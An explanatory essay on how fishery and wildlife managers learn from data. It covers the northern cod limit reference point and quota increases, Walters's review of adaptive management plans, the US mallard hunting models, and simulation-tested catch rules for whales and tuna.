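Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, traced this conclusion to an assumption about survey errors. The standard method treated the survey's count of each age group as a separate measurement with its own random error. But if the net works badly one autumn, it will miss both three-year-olds and eight-year-olds. The scientists were using ten age groups, so one bad survey could look like ten independent pieces of evidence. The 1986 survey probably misled them this way, since it was too high for every age group.

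Myers and Cadigan also found a sudden die-off when they kept the standard assumption, but that result required the 1991 stock to have been three times as large as in the mid-1980s, which they considered completely unrealistic. When they let errors in the same year rise and fall together, the model fitted the data much better and the die-off disappeared. In this version of the model, the decline began around 1985, and fishing mortality among the older cod was above 1 in 1989 and 1990. With no other causes of death, a rate of 1 removes about 63 per cent of the fish in a year.

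With the 1993 data added, the improved model did find higher natural mortality from 1991 on, but Myers and Cadigan distrusted the result because few people had sampled the 1993 catch and the errors still followed a strange pattern. They concluded that overfishing had been heavy enough to cause the collapse whether or not natural mortality had also risen.

Thirty years later, scientists still disagree about how much each cause contributed. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) links some of the deaths in the early 1990s to the collapse of capelin, a small fish that cod eat. The department also accepts that some deaths its model counts as natural may be unreported catches. Starved cod and unreported catches look the same in the data because both disappear from the surveys without appearing in the landings. Walters and Holling saw this confusion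 between the effects of management and environment as a weakness of passive learning. Here it affects what managers should do next, because a lower quota does much less for a stock that is short of food.

### A lower limit

Canada judges its fish stocks against two reference points, which separate a critical, a cautious and a healthy zone. Below the lower point, called the limit, the stock is suffering serious harm and fishing should be as low as possible, according to a technical briefing by Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2024). Below the upper point, managers must reduce catches step by step so that the stock does not fall to the limit.

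From 2010, the limit for northern cod was the average spawning stock of the 1980s, the last period in which a reasonable number of young fish appeared. At a review in October 2023, scientists moved the model's starting year from 1983 back to 1954 and added surveys of young cod and data on capelin. They also redefined the limit as 40 per cent of the spawning stock that would give the largest sustainable catch.

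The old model estimated the 2021 stock at 411,000 tonnes, or 0.52 times the limit. The new one estimated it at 368,000 tonnes, or 1.16 times the limit. The stock moved from the critical zone to the cautious zone even though the estimate of its size had gone down slightly. Fisheries and Oceans Canada says this happened because the new limit was lower.

Dividing each stock estimate by its multiple of the limit shows how far the limit has moved. Stocks and limits are in thousands of tonnes.

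| Assessment | Spawning stock | Multiple of the limit | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, for 2021 | 411 | 0.52 | 790 |
| New model, for 2021 | 368 | 1.16 | 317 |
| 2024 | 342 | 1.24 | 276 |
| 2025 | 524 | 2.02 | 259 |
| 2026 | 542 | 2.28 | 238 |

Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024), the first assessment to use the new limit, describes the old limit as roughly 40 per cent higher than the new one. This is probably an error, because the new limit is 40 per cent of the old one in the figures for 2021.

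There were good arguments for changing the limit. Jake Rice, the department's former chief scientist, told Sustainable Fisheries UW that colder, fresher water had made the sea less productive, and that fishery managers all agreed the old rebuilding target was out of reach. If Rice is right, keeping the old limit could have kept the fishery nearly closed for decades while people waited for a recovery that could not happen.

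But the scientist who leads the assessment had recommended a different limit. In *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model*, Regular (2025) based it on the number of spawners needed to produce half the maximum number of young fish. The stock size that gives the largest catch depends on how fast cod grow, how many die naturally and which sizes the fleet catches, all of which have changed since the 1950s. Regular found that the choice of years to average over could shift that stock size by about a million tonnes. A limit set at 40 per cent of it would then shift by about 400,000 tonnes, more than the whole spawning stock in 2021. Different assumptions about natural deaths moved this kind of limit by 260,000 tonnes, but moved the kind Regular preferred by only 48,000.

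The review chose the catch-based limit because it accounts for more of the stock's biology and fits national policy. The scientists averaged over all the years since 1954 to avoid favouring recent conditions, but the average still changes as each new year is added. If more cod die of natural causes, there is less to gain from leaving them in the water, so the stock size that gives the largest catch is smaller and the limit goes down. Fisheries and Oceans Canada warned in 2024 that a rise in natural deaths would therefore make the same amount of cod look healthier.

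### The reopening and the 2026 assessment

The 2024 assessment offered little support for increasing the catch. It put the chance that the stock was in the critical zone at 22 per cent and projected that this would rise to 42 per cent by 2027 even with no fishing. Before the government decided whether to reopen the commercial fishery, the conservation charity Oceana Canada (2024) pointed out that growth had stalled, even though the stock now counted as above the limit. The government reopened the fishery that summer with a quota of 18,000 tonnes. The change was smaller than it sounds, because an inshore fishery had continued under the moratorium and was already allowed about 13,000 tonnes a year.

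The next assessment, Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025), put the stock at 524,000 tonnes, twice the limit, with a less than 1 per cent chance of being in the critical zone. The department still thought the stock more likely to shrink than to grow over the next three years, even without fishing. The government raised the quota to 38,000 tonnes.

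In 2026 the estimate was 542,000 tonnes, or 2.28 times the limit. The department had by then set the upper reference point at twice the limit, and it rated the stock healthy with a probability of 70 per cent. In June the government raised the quota to 59,000 tonnes. In *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026), Fisheries and Oceans Canada said the healthy rating made a larger fishery possible.

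Much of the improvement between the last two assessments came from a lower limit. The ratio of the stock to the limit rose by 13 per cent, but the stock figure rose by only 3 per cent. The rest came from the fall in the limit from about 260,000 to about 238,000 tonnes. The healthy rating depends on this lower limit. The 2026 stock would be 1.96 times the limit implied in 2024, just inside the cautious zone, and 0.69 times the 1980s limit, still in the critical zone. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) reports more generally that the stock's perceived status has tended to improve with each assessment by more than changes in the amount of cod alone would justify.

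Estimates of the stock itself have also been unsteady. The next table gives scientists' estimates of the spawning stock at the start of each year, in thousands of tonnes, from three successive assessments.

| Year | 2024 assessment | 2025 assessment | 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 462 | 541 | 284 |
| 2023 | 425 | 496 | 291 |
| 2024 | 342 | 444 | 338 |
| 2025 | – | 524 | 449 |
| 2026 | – | – | 542 |

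In 2025 the scientists estimated that the stock was about the same size as it had been in 2022. A year later they cut the 2022 estimate almost in half, so the stock appeared to have nearly doubled since 2022. The stock did grow by the new estimates, including by 21 per cent during 2025 alone.

The instability seems to come mainly from the tagging data. Scientists tag live cod and ask fishers to send back the tags of any they catch. The share of tags returned helps the model estimate what share of the stock the fleet is catching. Tag returns should have risen with catches after the reopening, but they did not. The tags therefore suggested that the fleet was taking a smaller share of the stock than the catch records and surveys indicated. This conflict pulled the model's estimates in different directions, and past estimates shifted every time new data came in.

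For the 2026 assessment the scientists left out all tagging data from 2020 on, and the retrospective pattern disappeared. They call this an interim measure, because they don't know why fewer tags are coming back. Fishers may have stopped reporting them, or the scientists may be tagging too few cod in the north, where numbers appear to be growing. The surveys could also be inaccurate.

Excluding conflicting data will make almost any estimate steadier, but not necessarily more accurate. The scientists did publish their reason for the exclusion, and their new estimates for 2022 to 2025 are all lower than those made the year before, so they were not selecting only favorable data. The greater worry is that the department has lost the tags as a separate check on how hard the fleet is fishing, just as the quota is rising quickly.

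### Should a target follow the data?

Other fisheries also have to decide whether to revise their reference points when ocean conditions change. *Unintended consequences of climate-adaptive fisheries management targets* (Szuwalski, Hollowed and colleagues, 2023) compares managers who keep the old target for stock size with managers who adapt to climate change by recalculating the target from recent data.

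Both managers follow the same rule. They fish at a standard rate when the stock is at or above its target, fish less as it drops below the target, and stop when it reaches a fifth of the target. In the simplest simulation, the sea can at first support a stock of 1,000 units, and the target is 500. Halfway through, conditions worsen and the sea can support only 500. The manager with the fixed target sees that the stock is well below 500 and cuts back. The other manager lowers the target to 250, sees that the stock is above it, and keeps fishing at the standard rate. The second manager has correctly learned that the stock is less productive, and as a result fishes the struggling stock harder than the first manager does.

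According to the study's equations, the stock would eventually settle at about 346 units under the fixed target and yield 27 a year. Under the recalculated target, it would settle at 250 and yield 31. Recalculating the target would therefore increase the catch by about 17 per cent but reduce the stock by 28 per cent.

Szuwalski and colleagues then simulated snow crab in the eastern Bering Sea, which produce fewer young as the sea ice disappears. From 2030 to 2040, the recalculated target gave catches 19 per cent higher than the fixed target did. From 2050, the fixed target gave 10 per cent higher catches and left 28 per cent more crab in the sea. Across 539 fish stocks around the world, half of them becoming less productive and half more productive, recalculating raised the total catch by 3 per cent, while fixed targets left 8 per cent more fish. The stocks that had become less productive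 were 34 per cent smaller under recalculated targets, while catches from them were 10 per cent larger.

Whether learning helped therefore depends on what the manager wants. A manager who cares only about the catch usually gains a little from updating the target, though not in the long run for the crab. A manager who also wants to keep plenty of fish in the sea may do better to keep the target fixed. Here the manager's new belief about the stock is correct, and the trouble comes from the rule that turns that belief into a catch, unlike in the invented fishery, where both growth curves were wrong. Szuwalski and colleagues suggest fixed targets as a reasonable starting point, though not as the answer for every stock.

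Northern cod is not a direct test of their result, because Canada changed a danger limit rather than a target, and averages over seventy years of data instead of using only recent years. But the effect is in the same direction. When natural deaths rise, the limit falls and the stock looks better against it, so the limit protects the stock less than a fixed one would just when the stock is under stress.

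### The dispute over the quota

Supporters of the larger quota can point out that the fleet has been taking only a small part of the stock. Since 2004, fishing has killed less than about 5 per cent of the adult fish each year (a fishing mortality below 0.05), and far more have died of natural causes. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that the chance of the stock being in the critical zone at the start of 2029 ranges from 1 per cent with no fishing to 8 per cent with removals of 85,734 tonnes a year.

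These figures are reassuring, but the low fishing mortality comes from years of much smaller catches. Fishers reported landing about 28,000 tonnes in 2025, and if they fill a quota of 59,000, the rate will probably rise above 0.05. The forecasts have also changed quickly. In 2024 the department put the chance of the stock being in the critical zone three years later at 42 to 52 per cent, and in 2025 at 15 to 27 per cent, though the 2025 forecasts were for smaller catches. The estimated risk could presumably rise again just as quickly.

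In 2025, supporters also argued that the true position was probably better than it looked, because the model had been underestimating the stock and overestimating the limit, the reverse of the retrospective pattern in the 1980s. The next assessment weakened this argument by lowering the estimate for 2025 from 524,000 to 449,000 tonnes. The revision shows that managers could not count on the pattern to continue, but it doesn't show that the pattern was false, because the scientists had also changed which data they used.

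Carey Bonnell of Ocean Choice International, a fishing company, told Sustainable Fisheries UW that scientists assess the stock every year and that managers can change course if a survey has poor results. This is a safeguard, and scientists now have better methods and far more data than in the 1980s. But yearly assessments did not prevent the first collapse. They help only if the data show a decline in time and the government acts on it. The department has not yet defined a maximum fishing rate for northern cod, so the minister decides each year how to respond. Some other fisheries have committed in advance to a catch rule that they first tested in simulation.

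Critics think the government has moved too fast. In Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* (2026), the charity's fishery scientist Rebecca Schijns objects that the same amount of fish counted as critically depleted only a few years ago. The 2026 stock is indeed well below the old limit. The charity goes too far in saying that the amount of cod has not meaningfully increased, because the department's newest figures show clear growth in 2025. Oceans North (2026), another conservation group, had asked the government to keep total removals at 42,867 tonnes until the growth had lasted longer. It had supported the principle of updating the model in 2023, and its concern now is the remaining uncertainty.

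One of those uncertainties is recreational fishing, which the government extended to seven days a week in 2026. Nobody records these catches directly. The department used to estimate them from tag returns, at about 1,900 tonnes a year, but it no longer does so for the years since 2020 because of the unexplained drop in returns. Oceans North expects total removals to rise by about 55 per cent, to roughly 66,000 tonnes. For the closest case it examined, 64,301 tonnes, the department estimates a 5 per cent chance that the stock will be in the critical zone by 2029 and a 44 per cent chance that it will be smaller than in 2026.

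As of December 2026, nobody knows how this will turn out. The first season under the larger quota runs until the end of June 2027, and any effect on the spawning stock may take several years to show. If the stock shrinks, scientists will again have to work out how much of the loss came from fishing and how much from a shortage of capelin.

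## River, coast and waterfowl programmes: what happened when managers tried to learn

A manager can try to separate the effects of fishing from those of a food shortage by deliberately changing the amount of fishing and observing the result. Walters spent 20 years helping agencies plan such experiments for rivers and coasts, but most of the plans failed. The programme that sets duck-hunting rules in the United States has instead learned passively, updating its models from yearly counts since 1995. This makes it a good case for judging how much managers can learn without experimenting.

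### Twenty-five plans, seven experiments

Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, reviewed 25 planning exercises he had taken part in. Seven led to large experiments, but he thought only two of those were well designed, with enough replication and control sites. In two other cases, nobody could think of a practical experiment. The remaining 16 plans had disappeared or were stuck in repeated rounds of modelling.

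In seven cases the agencies went on paying for more data and more detailed models, apparently hoping to find the best policy without an experiment. At one workshop an official described the group's models as toys that "real models" would eventually replace. Walters doubted that more detail would help. A fish population model multiplies together the survival rates of eggs, fry and older fish. If one rate is double its true value, the predicted number of fish will be doubled too, however accurate the other rates are. A more detailed model needs more of these rates and has less data to support each one.

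Ten years later, in *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?* (2007), Walters reported more than 100 attempts at adaptive management. Most had never reached an experiment, and the few that did had serious trouble with monitoring. He attributed these failures to a lack of funding for the extra monitoring, decision makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the hard work of leading a new programme.

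These are one practitioner's judgements, and the 1997 tally covers only projects he worked on. They also describe failures to learn, which don't show that learning can make decisions worse. That would require an agency to draw a wrong lesson from its data and act on it.

### Causes that move together

Managers can easily draw the wrong lessons from past data, because several possible causes have often changed at the same time. Walters gives the example of the decline of wading birds in the Florida Everglades. Engineers had drained part of the wetland and changed how water flowed through the rest, and he expected detailed models to show that this could explain the decline. But the birds might also have moved to better nesting sites on the Atlantic coast, or bred less successfully because of changes in Florida Bay and the nearby estuaries.

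All three explanations fit the record, but they imply different policies. If drainage is to blame, restoring the natural flow should bring the birds back. If the birds have found better sites elsewhere, the state could spend heavily on restoration and see few of them return. Saying that all three causes probably matter doesn't help, because the manager needs to know how much difference the water flow makes.

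Past data can settle some disputes about causes. Below Libby Dam on the Kootenai River, white sturgeon had stopped producing enough young, and biologists suspected lower summer flows, a loss of nutrients or a loss of backwaters. Because these changes would have taken effect at different times, Walters and a colleague could rule out all but the lower flows. The loss of backwaters would have made the failure start many years earlier than it did, and the loss of nutrients several years later.

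Managers can misjudge even a single policy change because of when they make it. Lee (1999), in *Appraising Adaptive Management*, points out that agencies usually step in when a stock is doing exceptionally badly. The next few years will probably be better whatever the agency does, and the agency may credit its new policy for the improvement, which Lee calls "superstitious learning". This is more dangerous than abandoning an experiment, because the agency now has apparent evidence for a policy that may do nothing.

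### What a steady policy leaves unknown

A manager who keeps doing the same thing has a further problem, which a short calculation shows. Biologists often describe a salmon stock with the formula

ln(*R*/*S*) = *a* − *bS* + noise,

where *S* is again the number of spawners and *R* the number of returning fish, in millions. This is the falling curve from the Fraser River exercise in another form, with *a* = 1.96 and *b* = 0.44. The number *b* measures how much crowding reduces the offspring of each spawner, so the manager needs it to decide how many fish to let through.

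The usual way to estimate *b* is to fit a straight line to *n* years of data. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise and sd(*S*) that of the spawner numbers, the standard error of *b*, meaning the typical error in the estimate, is

*σ* / (sd(*S*) × √*n*).

Suppose that *σ* is 0.6 and the manager has 20 years of data.

| Standard deviation of spawner numbers (millions) | Standard error of *b* after 20 years | Years needed for a standard error of 0.27 |
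|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.34 | 500 |
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 20 |

A manager who holds the number of spawners nearly constant gets an estimate of *b* with a typical error three times as large as *b*, and can't tell whether crowding matters. Varying the number five times as much gives a rough but usable estimate in the same 20 years. The Fraser exercise assumed only half as much noise, which would halve all the errors, but the error with a nearly constant number of spawners would still be larger than *b*. The formula understates the errors, because it assumes that the spawner counts are exact and that ocean conditions were no better in years with many spawners.

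Williams and Brown (2013), in *Adaptive Management*, see the same weakness in any manager who picks the best level for a stock and tries to correct every departure from it. The better such managers keep the stock at that level, the less they can learn from their data.

Dam operators on the Columbia River released extra water every spring to speed young salmon to the sea, at a cost of more than $40 million a year in lost electricity. Hatcheries, river habitat and survival at sea were changing at the same time, so nobody could tell what effect the extra water had. Walters suggested alternating years of high and ordinary flow, which would have lost less electricity and shown whether more salmon survived in the high-flow years.

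### What an experiment costs and who pays

Many experiments are far more expensive than that. Walters reported that releasing fewer hatchery salmon off British Columbia, to test whether they were crowding out wild fish, could cost $10 million to $100 million a year in lost catches. Fish and birds may also take a decade or two to respond fully. If planners discount the future at 3 per cent a year, a benefit 20 years away counts for 55 per cent of its value, and one 40 years away for 31 per cent. Today's users pay for knowledge that mostly helps the next generation. Walters answered that societies already accept such costs when they create parks or limit logging.

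The people who lose out from an experiment may also have little say in it. Lee notes that these experiments change how people earn a living, and that people who live in protected areas in poorer countries are often vulnerable and poorly represented when officials make decisions. In Lee's view, an experiment should begin only after the opposing sides have agreed on the questions it is to answer. Such agreement can be hard to reach. On Australia's Great Barrier Reef, environmental groups bitterly opposed a plan to test the effects of fishing. They wanted more reefs closed to fishing and thought the evaluation could be done with computer models.

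Sometimes the informative experiment is a bad idea. Biologists had argued for decades about whether fishing or the environment caused the swings in the number of young Pacific halibut. To find out, managers would have had to keep allowing heavy fishing while the stock was declining. Walters agreed that this would be too costly and too risky.

But Walters thought most objections were weaker, because they wrongly assumed that not experimenting was safe. In the Everglades, the snail kite, a bird of prey, thrives in areas with regulated water levels, so an experiment with more natural flows might harm it. Keeping the present levels may also harm wading birds and other species, and nobody knows by how much. Walters wanted managers to compare both risks.

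Walters made a similar argument about money. Nuclear power plants on the Hudson River were sucking in fish larvae, and environmental groups wanted cooling towers that could cost $1 billion. The plants could instead shut down for refuelling at the same time every second year, so that biologists could compare years with many and few larval deaths. This would cost several million dollars a year. If there was even a 10 per cent chance that a court would order the towers, the expected cost of carrying on as before was $100 million. The comparison slightly favours the experiment, because if the plants proved to do serious harm, their owners would pay for both the experiment and the towers. But a refuelling schedule is much easier to reverse than a cooling tower, which Walters considered a strong reason to try the schedule first.

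Experiments on ecosystems are also difficult to replicate. There is only one Everglades, so an agency cannot run anything like an AI developer's A/B test there. An agency with a single river can still compare the years before and after a change, but it has to estimate what would have happened without the change, and it may get that wrong.

### The mallard programme

Duck hunters and officials in the United States avoided most of these costs by learning from ordinary hunting seasons. According to *Accumulating evidence in ecology* (2019), they had argued since the 1960s about how strictly to limit mallard hunting, and repeated studies of its effect on the population gave mixed results.

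Suppose 30 of every 100 mallards would die in a year without hunting, and hunters shoot 10. If hunting deaths are additive, the other 90 birds still die at the usual rate, so about 37 die in all. If hunting deaths are compensatory, fewer of the others die, perhaps because they have more food, and the total stays at 30. Managers can allow much more hunting in the second case.

In 1995 the federal government adopted four candidate models instead of trying to settle the argument first. Each model combined an assumption about hunting deaths (additive or compensatory) with one about the effect of crowding on breeding (weak or strong), and each started with a weight of 25 per cent. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) describes the yearly cycle. Air crews count ducks and ponds in spring. A computer program then selects a closed, restrictive, moderate or liberal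 season, depending on which should give the largest long-run harvest given those counts and the current weights. Each model predicts the next spring's count, and after that count the weights are updated with Bayes' theorem to favour the models that came closest.

Koons, Riecke and colleagues (2022), in *A niche for null models in adaptive resource management*, report how far the weights had moved by 2019.

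| Hunting deaths | Effect of crowding on breeding | Weight in 1995 | Weight in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Weak | 25% | 72% |
| Compensatory | Weak | 25% | 28% |
| Additive | Strong | 25% | near 0 |
| Compensatory | Strong | 25% | near 0 |

The counts nearly ruled out a strong crowding effect, but they provided much less evidence about hunting, the subject of the argument. Over 24 years, the odds that hunting deaths add to natural deaths rose from even to about 2.6 to 1, an average change of only about 4 per cent a year. The evidence on hunting was probably weaker because nobody varied the hunting to test its effect, whereas the mallard population varied widely, between about 7 and 12 million.

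Even the move to 2.6 to 1 may be misleading. Harvest rates have tended to change with the number of ducks, and none of the four models includes deaths caused directly by crowding. If crowded years also have heavier hunting, the models will attribute some deaths from crowding to hunting. Koons and colleagues warn that the support for additive deaths may come from this confusion.

They also tested the forecasts for 1996 to 2019 against a simple rule, that next year's count will equal this year's. The rule's typical error was no larger than that of the best of the four models. Its bias, the average error that shows whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low, was less than a sixth of the best model's and about an eighth of that of the four models' weighted average. Another simple rule, which also used the number of ponds, had even less bias.

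The Service could not manage hunting with either rule, because neither includes hunting. But the comparison shows that a high weight doesn't necessarily mean a model forecasts well. The weights always add up to 100 per cent, so one model can have a high weight even if all four are poor. Koons and colleagues, who include the programme's coordinator, Scott Boomer, suggest using simple rules as a benchmark and replacing models that can't beat them. This would show when all the models forecast badly, but it would not detect the forecast trap, in which the model that forecasts well recommends the wrong policy.

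### Changing the set of models

The Service did revise its models, and Williams and Brown use the programme as their main example of double-loop learning. In 1997 it added mallards from the Great Lakes. In 2002 it overhauled all four models because their predictions had been far from the counts, and added correction terms to bring the predictions closer. Koons and colleagues point out that these terms reduced the errors without really explaining them. In 2008 the Service moved Alaskan mallards to a separate western stock and rescaled the models.

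The 2008 change also affected the rule for closing the season. Since 2003 the programme had ruled out a closed season if there were at least 5.5 million mallards. When it stopped counting the Alaskan birds, the Service first lowered this threshold to 5.25 million, but simulations suggested that closures would become 70 per cent more frequent in the middle of the country. It settled on 4.75 million, which kept the expected results the same. This is a reasonable way to adjust for a change in which birds are counted, but it means the Service chose the threshold partly for its effect on hunters and not purely as a biological safety limit.

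The Service made its largest revision in 2022, when it replaced the four mallard models with one. The new model combines data from counts, leg bands and the ages of shot birds, and the Service re-estimates its parameters every year. The model estimates where hunting deaths fall between fully additive and fully compensatory, rather than assuming one or the other.

The 2024 estimates imply that 76 per cent of adult males would survive a year without hunting. In a liberal season, hunters kill about 14 per cent of them, including birds they hit but never find. Survival would fall to 66 per cent if those deaths were fully additive and stay at 76 per cent if they were fully compensatory. The new model's estimate is about 69 per cent, roughly two-thirds of the way from fully compensatory to fully additive.

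If that is right, neither of the original hypotheses was true for these birds, so the old set of models was misspecified. More years of reweighting would have moved the weight towards the less wrong hypothesis without ever reaching the answer in between. But the new model's survival formula still leaves out crowding, so the confusion that Koons and colleagues describe could also affect this estimate.

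None of this shows that learning harmed the ducks or the hunters. A model with additive deaths and a weak crowding effect is the most cautious of the original four, so relying on it too much would reduce hunting somewhat rather than endanger the population. Williams and Brown credit the programme with calming a bitter dispute. Nobody seems to have compared the programme's hunting seasons with those a manager would have chosen without the yearly updates, so the value of the information is unknown.

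### Fewer ducks and less money

Mallards have since become scarcer. The Service's estimate for the middle of the continent fell from 11.9 million in 2016 to 6.2 million in 2023, then rose to 6.6 million in 2024. The programme still recommended liberal seasons for 2024 and 2025. In 2026 the mallard count was the lowest in 33 years, according to Split Reed's *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low* (2026), although the total number of ducks hardly changed. Ducks Unlimited, a conservation group whose members include many hunters, expects the Service to recommend liberal seasons again for 2027–28.

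Speakers at the group's 2026 outlook blamed drought and lost wetlands, which they said currently affect duck numbers far more than hunting does. They are probably right about the yearly changes, since ducks need ponds to breed. But if the season is liberal every year, hunting can't explain much of the change from one year to the next, even if it keeps the population well below what it would otherwise be. To measure how much hunting lowers the population, managers would need to vary the hunting more.

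The programme also has less money to collect data. In the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's (2024) report on its working group's 2023 meeting, the survey branch said its operations budget had fallen by 21 per cent since 2015 and the agency had about half as many pilots as seven or eight years earlier. Boomer and Fred Johnson, a scientist who helped develop the programme, said at the meeting that the programme faced an "emerging crisis". They thought it had grown rigid and could break down after a budget cut or another shock.

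More recently, the Wisconsin Waterfowl Association, a hunters' group, has said that the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service is withdrawing from the programme and leaving states to pay for their own research. The Service published a report for the 2026 season, so it has not abandoned the programme. In June 2026 it issued a rule changing the administrative process for authorising hunting seasons, which until then had required new regulations every year (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 2026).

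### Why agencies avoid real tests

Walters thought that avoiding experiments often made sense for the officials involved. An experiment has immediate downsides and may fail in public, while a delay has few downsides at first. The problem may go away by itself or become someone else's to deal with. Many officials also believed that admitting uncertainty would weaken them in negotiations. Scientists could add to the delay by arguing that the agency should first fund more research into their own subjects.

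Johnson and Pine (2026) argue in *Governing for Learning* that failures of adaptive management are a predictable result of what institutions reward. An agency that promotes people for following procedure and avoiding conflict will eventually have leaders who are good at both and reluctant to test their own policies. It may call a programme adaptive without writing down any competing hypotheses or saying which results would change the policy.

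Johnson and Pine would require agencies to assess in writing whether a problem suits adaptive management before calling their work by that name. They would also have each programme record its decisions and the reasons for them, hire a specialist without a policy agenda to run the process, and reward managers who change course in response to evidence. These proposals draw on long experience, but the essay presents no data and doesn't show that agencies with such rules learn more.

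The mallard programme partly supports their argument. Johnson and Pine praise its yearly updating. But they say managers came to see its objective, the largest possible long-term harvest, as a poor measure of what hunters wanted, which was to take part and enjoy the hunt. The programme may have lasted so long because officials never had to choose a season they thought second-best just to learn from it. At the 2023 meeting, some groups of participants said the programme should perhaps have put more emphasis on research and experiments.

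## Whales and tuna: testing a management rule in simulation before using it

Walters found few agencies willing to experiment on a real river or coast, but many fisheries agencies now experiment in simulation. In management strategy evaluation (MSE), scientists simulate decades of using a rule for setting catches on many simulated stocks, and see what happens to the fish and the fishery before anyone uses the rule at sea. The rule, called a management procedure, specifies in advance which data to collect, how to analyse them and how to turn the result into a catch limit.

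The approach is still spreading. Ligaiula (2026), in *WCPFC23 adopts new management rules for Pacific bluefin tuna*, reports that the two commissions responsible for the species will apply a single procedure from January 2027. The procedures for whales and southern bluefin tuna are much older and have had very different histories.

### One simulated year

An MSE starts with objectives that a computer can check. Scientists can test for "a 50 per cent chance of reaching 30 per cent of the original stock by 2035" by counting the simulated runs that succeed, but "rebuild the stock" is too vague to test this way.

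The scientists then build a range of operating models. Each is a simulated "true" stock that fits the historical record, but the models differ on questions that nobody can settle yet. The fish may breed quickly in one model and slowly in another, and in a third the fleet may land more than it reports. The simulated manager receives only the data the operating model generates, not the model itself.

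Suppose the true stock is 1,000 tonnes and the rule is to catch 15 per cent of whatever the survey finds. One year then goes as follows:

1. The computer generates a survey reading with a realistic error. This year it is 1,200 tonnes.
2. The rule gives a catch of 180 tonnes. An accurate survey would have given 150.
3. The computer removes 180 tonnes from the true stock and adds the year's growth, 140 tonnes.
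4. The next year starts with 960 tonnes, and the next survey measures that stock.

The fourth step makes this a closed loop. If scientists only checked the rule against old records, they would be using data from a stock that had responded to catches the rule did not set.

One survey reading that is too high does little damage, because the next is likely to be closer to the true stock and the rule sets a smaller catch when the stock is smaller. But if the survey reads 20 per cent too high every year and growth stays at 140 tonnes, the stock will settle at about 780 tonnes instead of 930.

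Scientists run each candidate rule for many simulated years on every operating model, and repeat this with fresh random errors. They compare how large the catches are, how much catches vary, and how often the stock falls too low. Rademeyer, Plagányi and Butterworth (2007) note that the goals of large catches, steady catches and a safe stock conflict, so managers with the simulation results still have to decide how much catch to give up for a safer stock.

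### A simple model for whales

The International Whaling Commission (IWC), a body of governments that regulates whaling, voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985/86 season. According to the IWC's *The 'moratorium'*, this was partly because its members could not agree on catch limits, since the method then in use needed information that scientists did not have. The IWC's Scientific Committee spent more than eight years developing a replacement, the Revised Management Procedure, designed for the limited data it had and expected to get. The Norwegian Computing Center's *Documentation of CLA* records that in 1991 the committee tested several methods on simulated populations and chose one by a scientist named Cooke.

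The core of the procedure, the Catch Limit Algorithm, uses only past catches and estimates of the number of whales, with their margins of error. Its population model has no age groups and treats the whales as a single stock. Let *P* be the number of whales, *D* that number as a share of the number before whaling, and *µ* a measure of how fast the stock can grow. The catch limit is

3*µ*(*D* − 0.54)*P*,

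or zero if *D* is below 0.54. With 10,000 whales, a *µ* of 0.02 and a stock at 80 per cent of its original size, the limit is 156 whales a year. At 60 per cent it is 36. Nobody knows *µ* or *D* exactly, so the algorithm works out the limit for the whole range of plausible values and uses one slightly below the middle. Poorer surveys therefore usually mean smaller catches.

Real whales have age groups, and often several breeding populations that overlap at sea. But surveys are imprecise and years apart, so scientists cannot estimate every number a realistic model needs. The committee instead put these complications into the operating models and checked whether the simple model still gave safe catch limits.

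This standard differs from forecast accuracy. In Boettiger's simulated fishery, a manager who compared forecasts would reject Model 1, even though using it led to better stocks and catches.

According to Hammond and Donovan, the trials covered a wide range of uncertainty about how whale populations grow, and errors in the catch records and surveys. But Martien, Gregovich and Punt point out in *Defining the appropriate ‘Unit-To-Conserve’ under the International Whaling Commission’s Revised Management Procedure* that most of the original trials had either one population or two that never exchanged members. None tested the algorithm across a range of rates at which whales move between populations.

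This matters because whalers may hunt mostly near port. Suppose managers set a limit of 100 for what they think is one stock of 2,000 whales, but the whales form two separate stocks of 1,000. If the whalers take all 100 from the nearer stock, they remove 10 per cent of it, twice the share the managers intended. The IWC therefore requires further trials for each species and region. For Bryde's whales in the North Pacific, IWC scientists compared a hypothesis in which there are two separate stocks with one in which the stocks mix in part of the area, and used the results to decide which versions of the procedure were acceptable.

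The trials may also have been too short. Scientists had tuned the algorithm using the level of the simulated stock after 100 years. In *A note on tuning the Catch Limit Algorithm for commercial baleen whaling*, Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder (2008) found that stocks approach their final level very slowly, and therefore proposed a test of 300 years.

### Why the IWC never used it

The IWC's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) accepted the procedure and barred anyone from changing it without the Commission's instruction. It also said that nobody should use the procedure until members had agreed on a wider scheme, including inspectors, observers and ways to keep total catches within the limits. Members had good reason to worry about enforcement, because they had just learned that the Soviet Union had failed to report large numbers of whales it had killed. A catch limit does little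 if whalers ignore it, and false catch records distort the calculation of the next limit.

The members never agreed on the scheme. They disputed who should pay for it, how to verify catches, and whether adopting it should end the moratorium. In 2005 Japan proposed a version that would have ended the moratorium. The proposal needed three-quarters of the votes but received 23 in favour and 29 against, with 5 abstentions. A year later the working group reported an impasse.

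Some whaling countries have used the algorithm anyway. Norway uses it for minke whales (Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder, 2006, *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm*). Japan resumed commercial whaling in its own waters in 2019, and the Fisheries Agency of Japan publishes catch limits calculated in line with the IWC's procedure, including limits for fin whales in 2023. For several species, Japan tuned the algorithm so that a standard simulated stock ends at 60 per cent of its original size, while the IWC had chosen 72 per cent. The two versions use the same science but reflect different choices about how many whales to leave in the sea.

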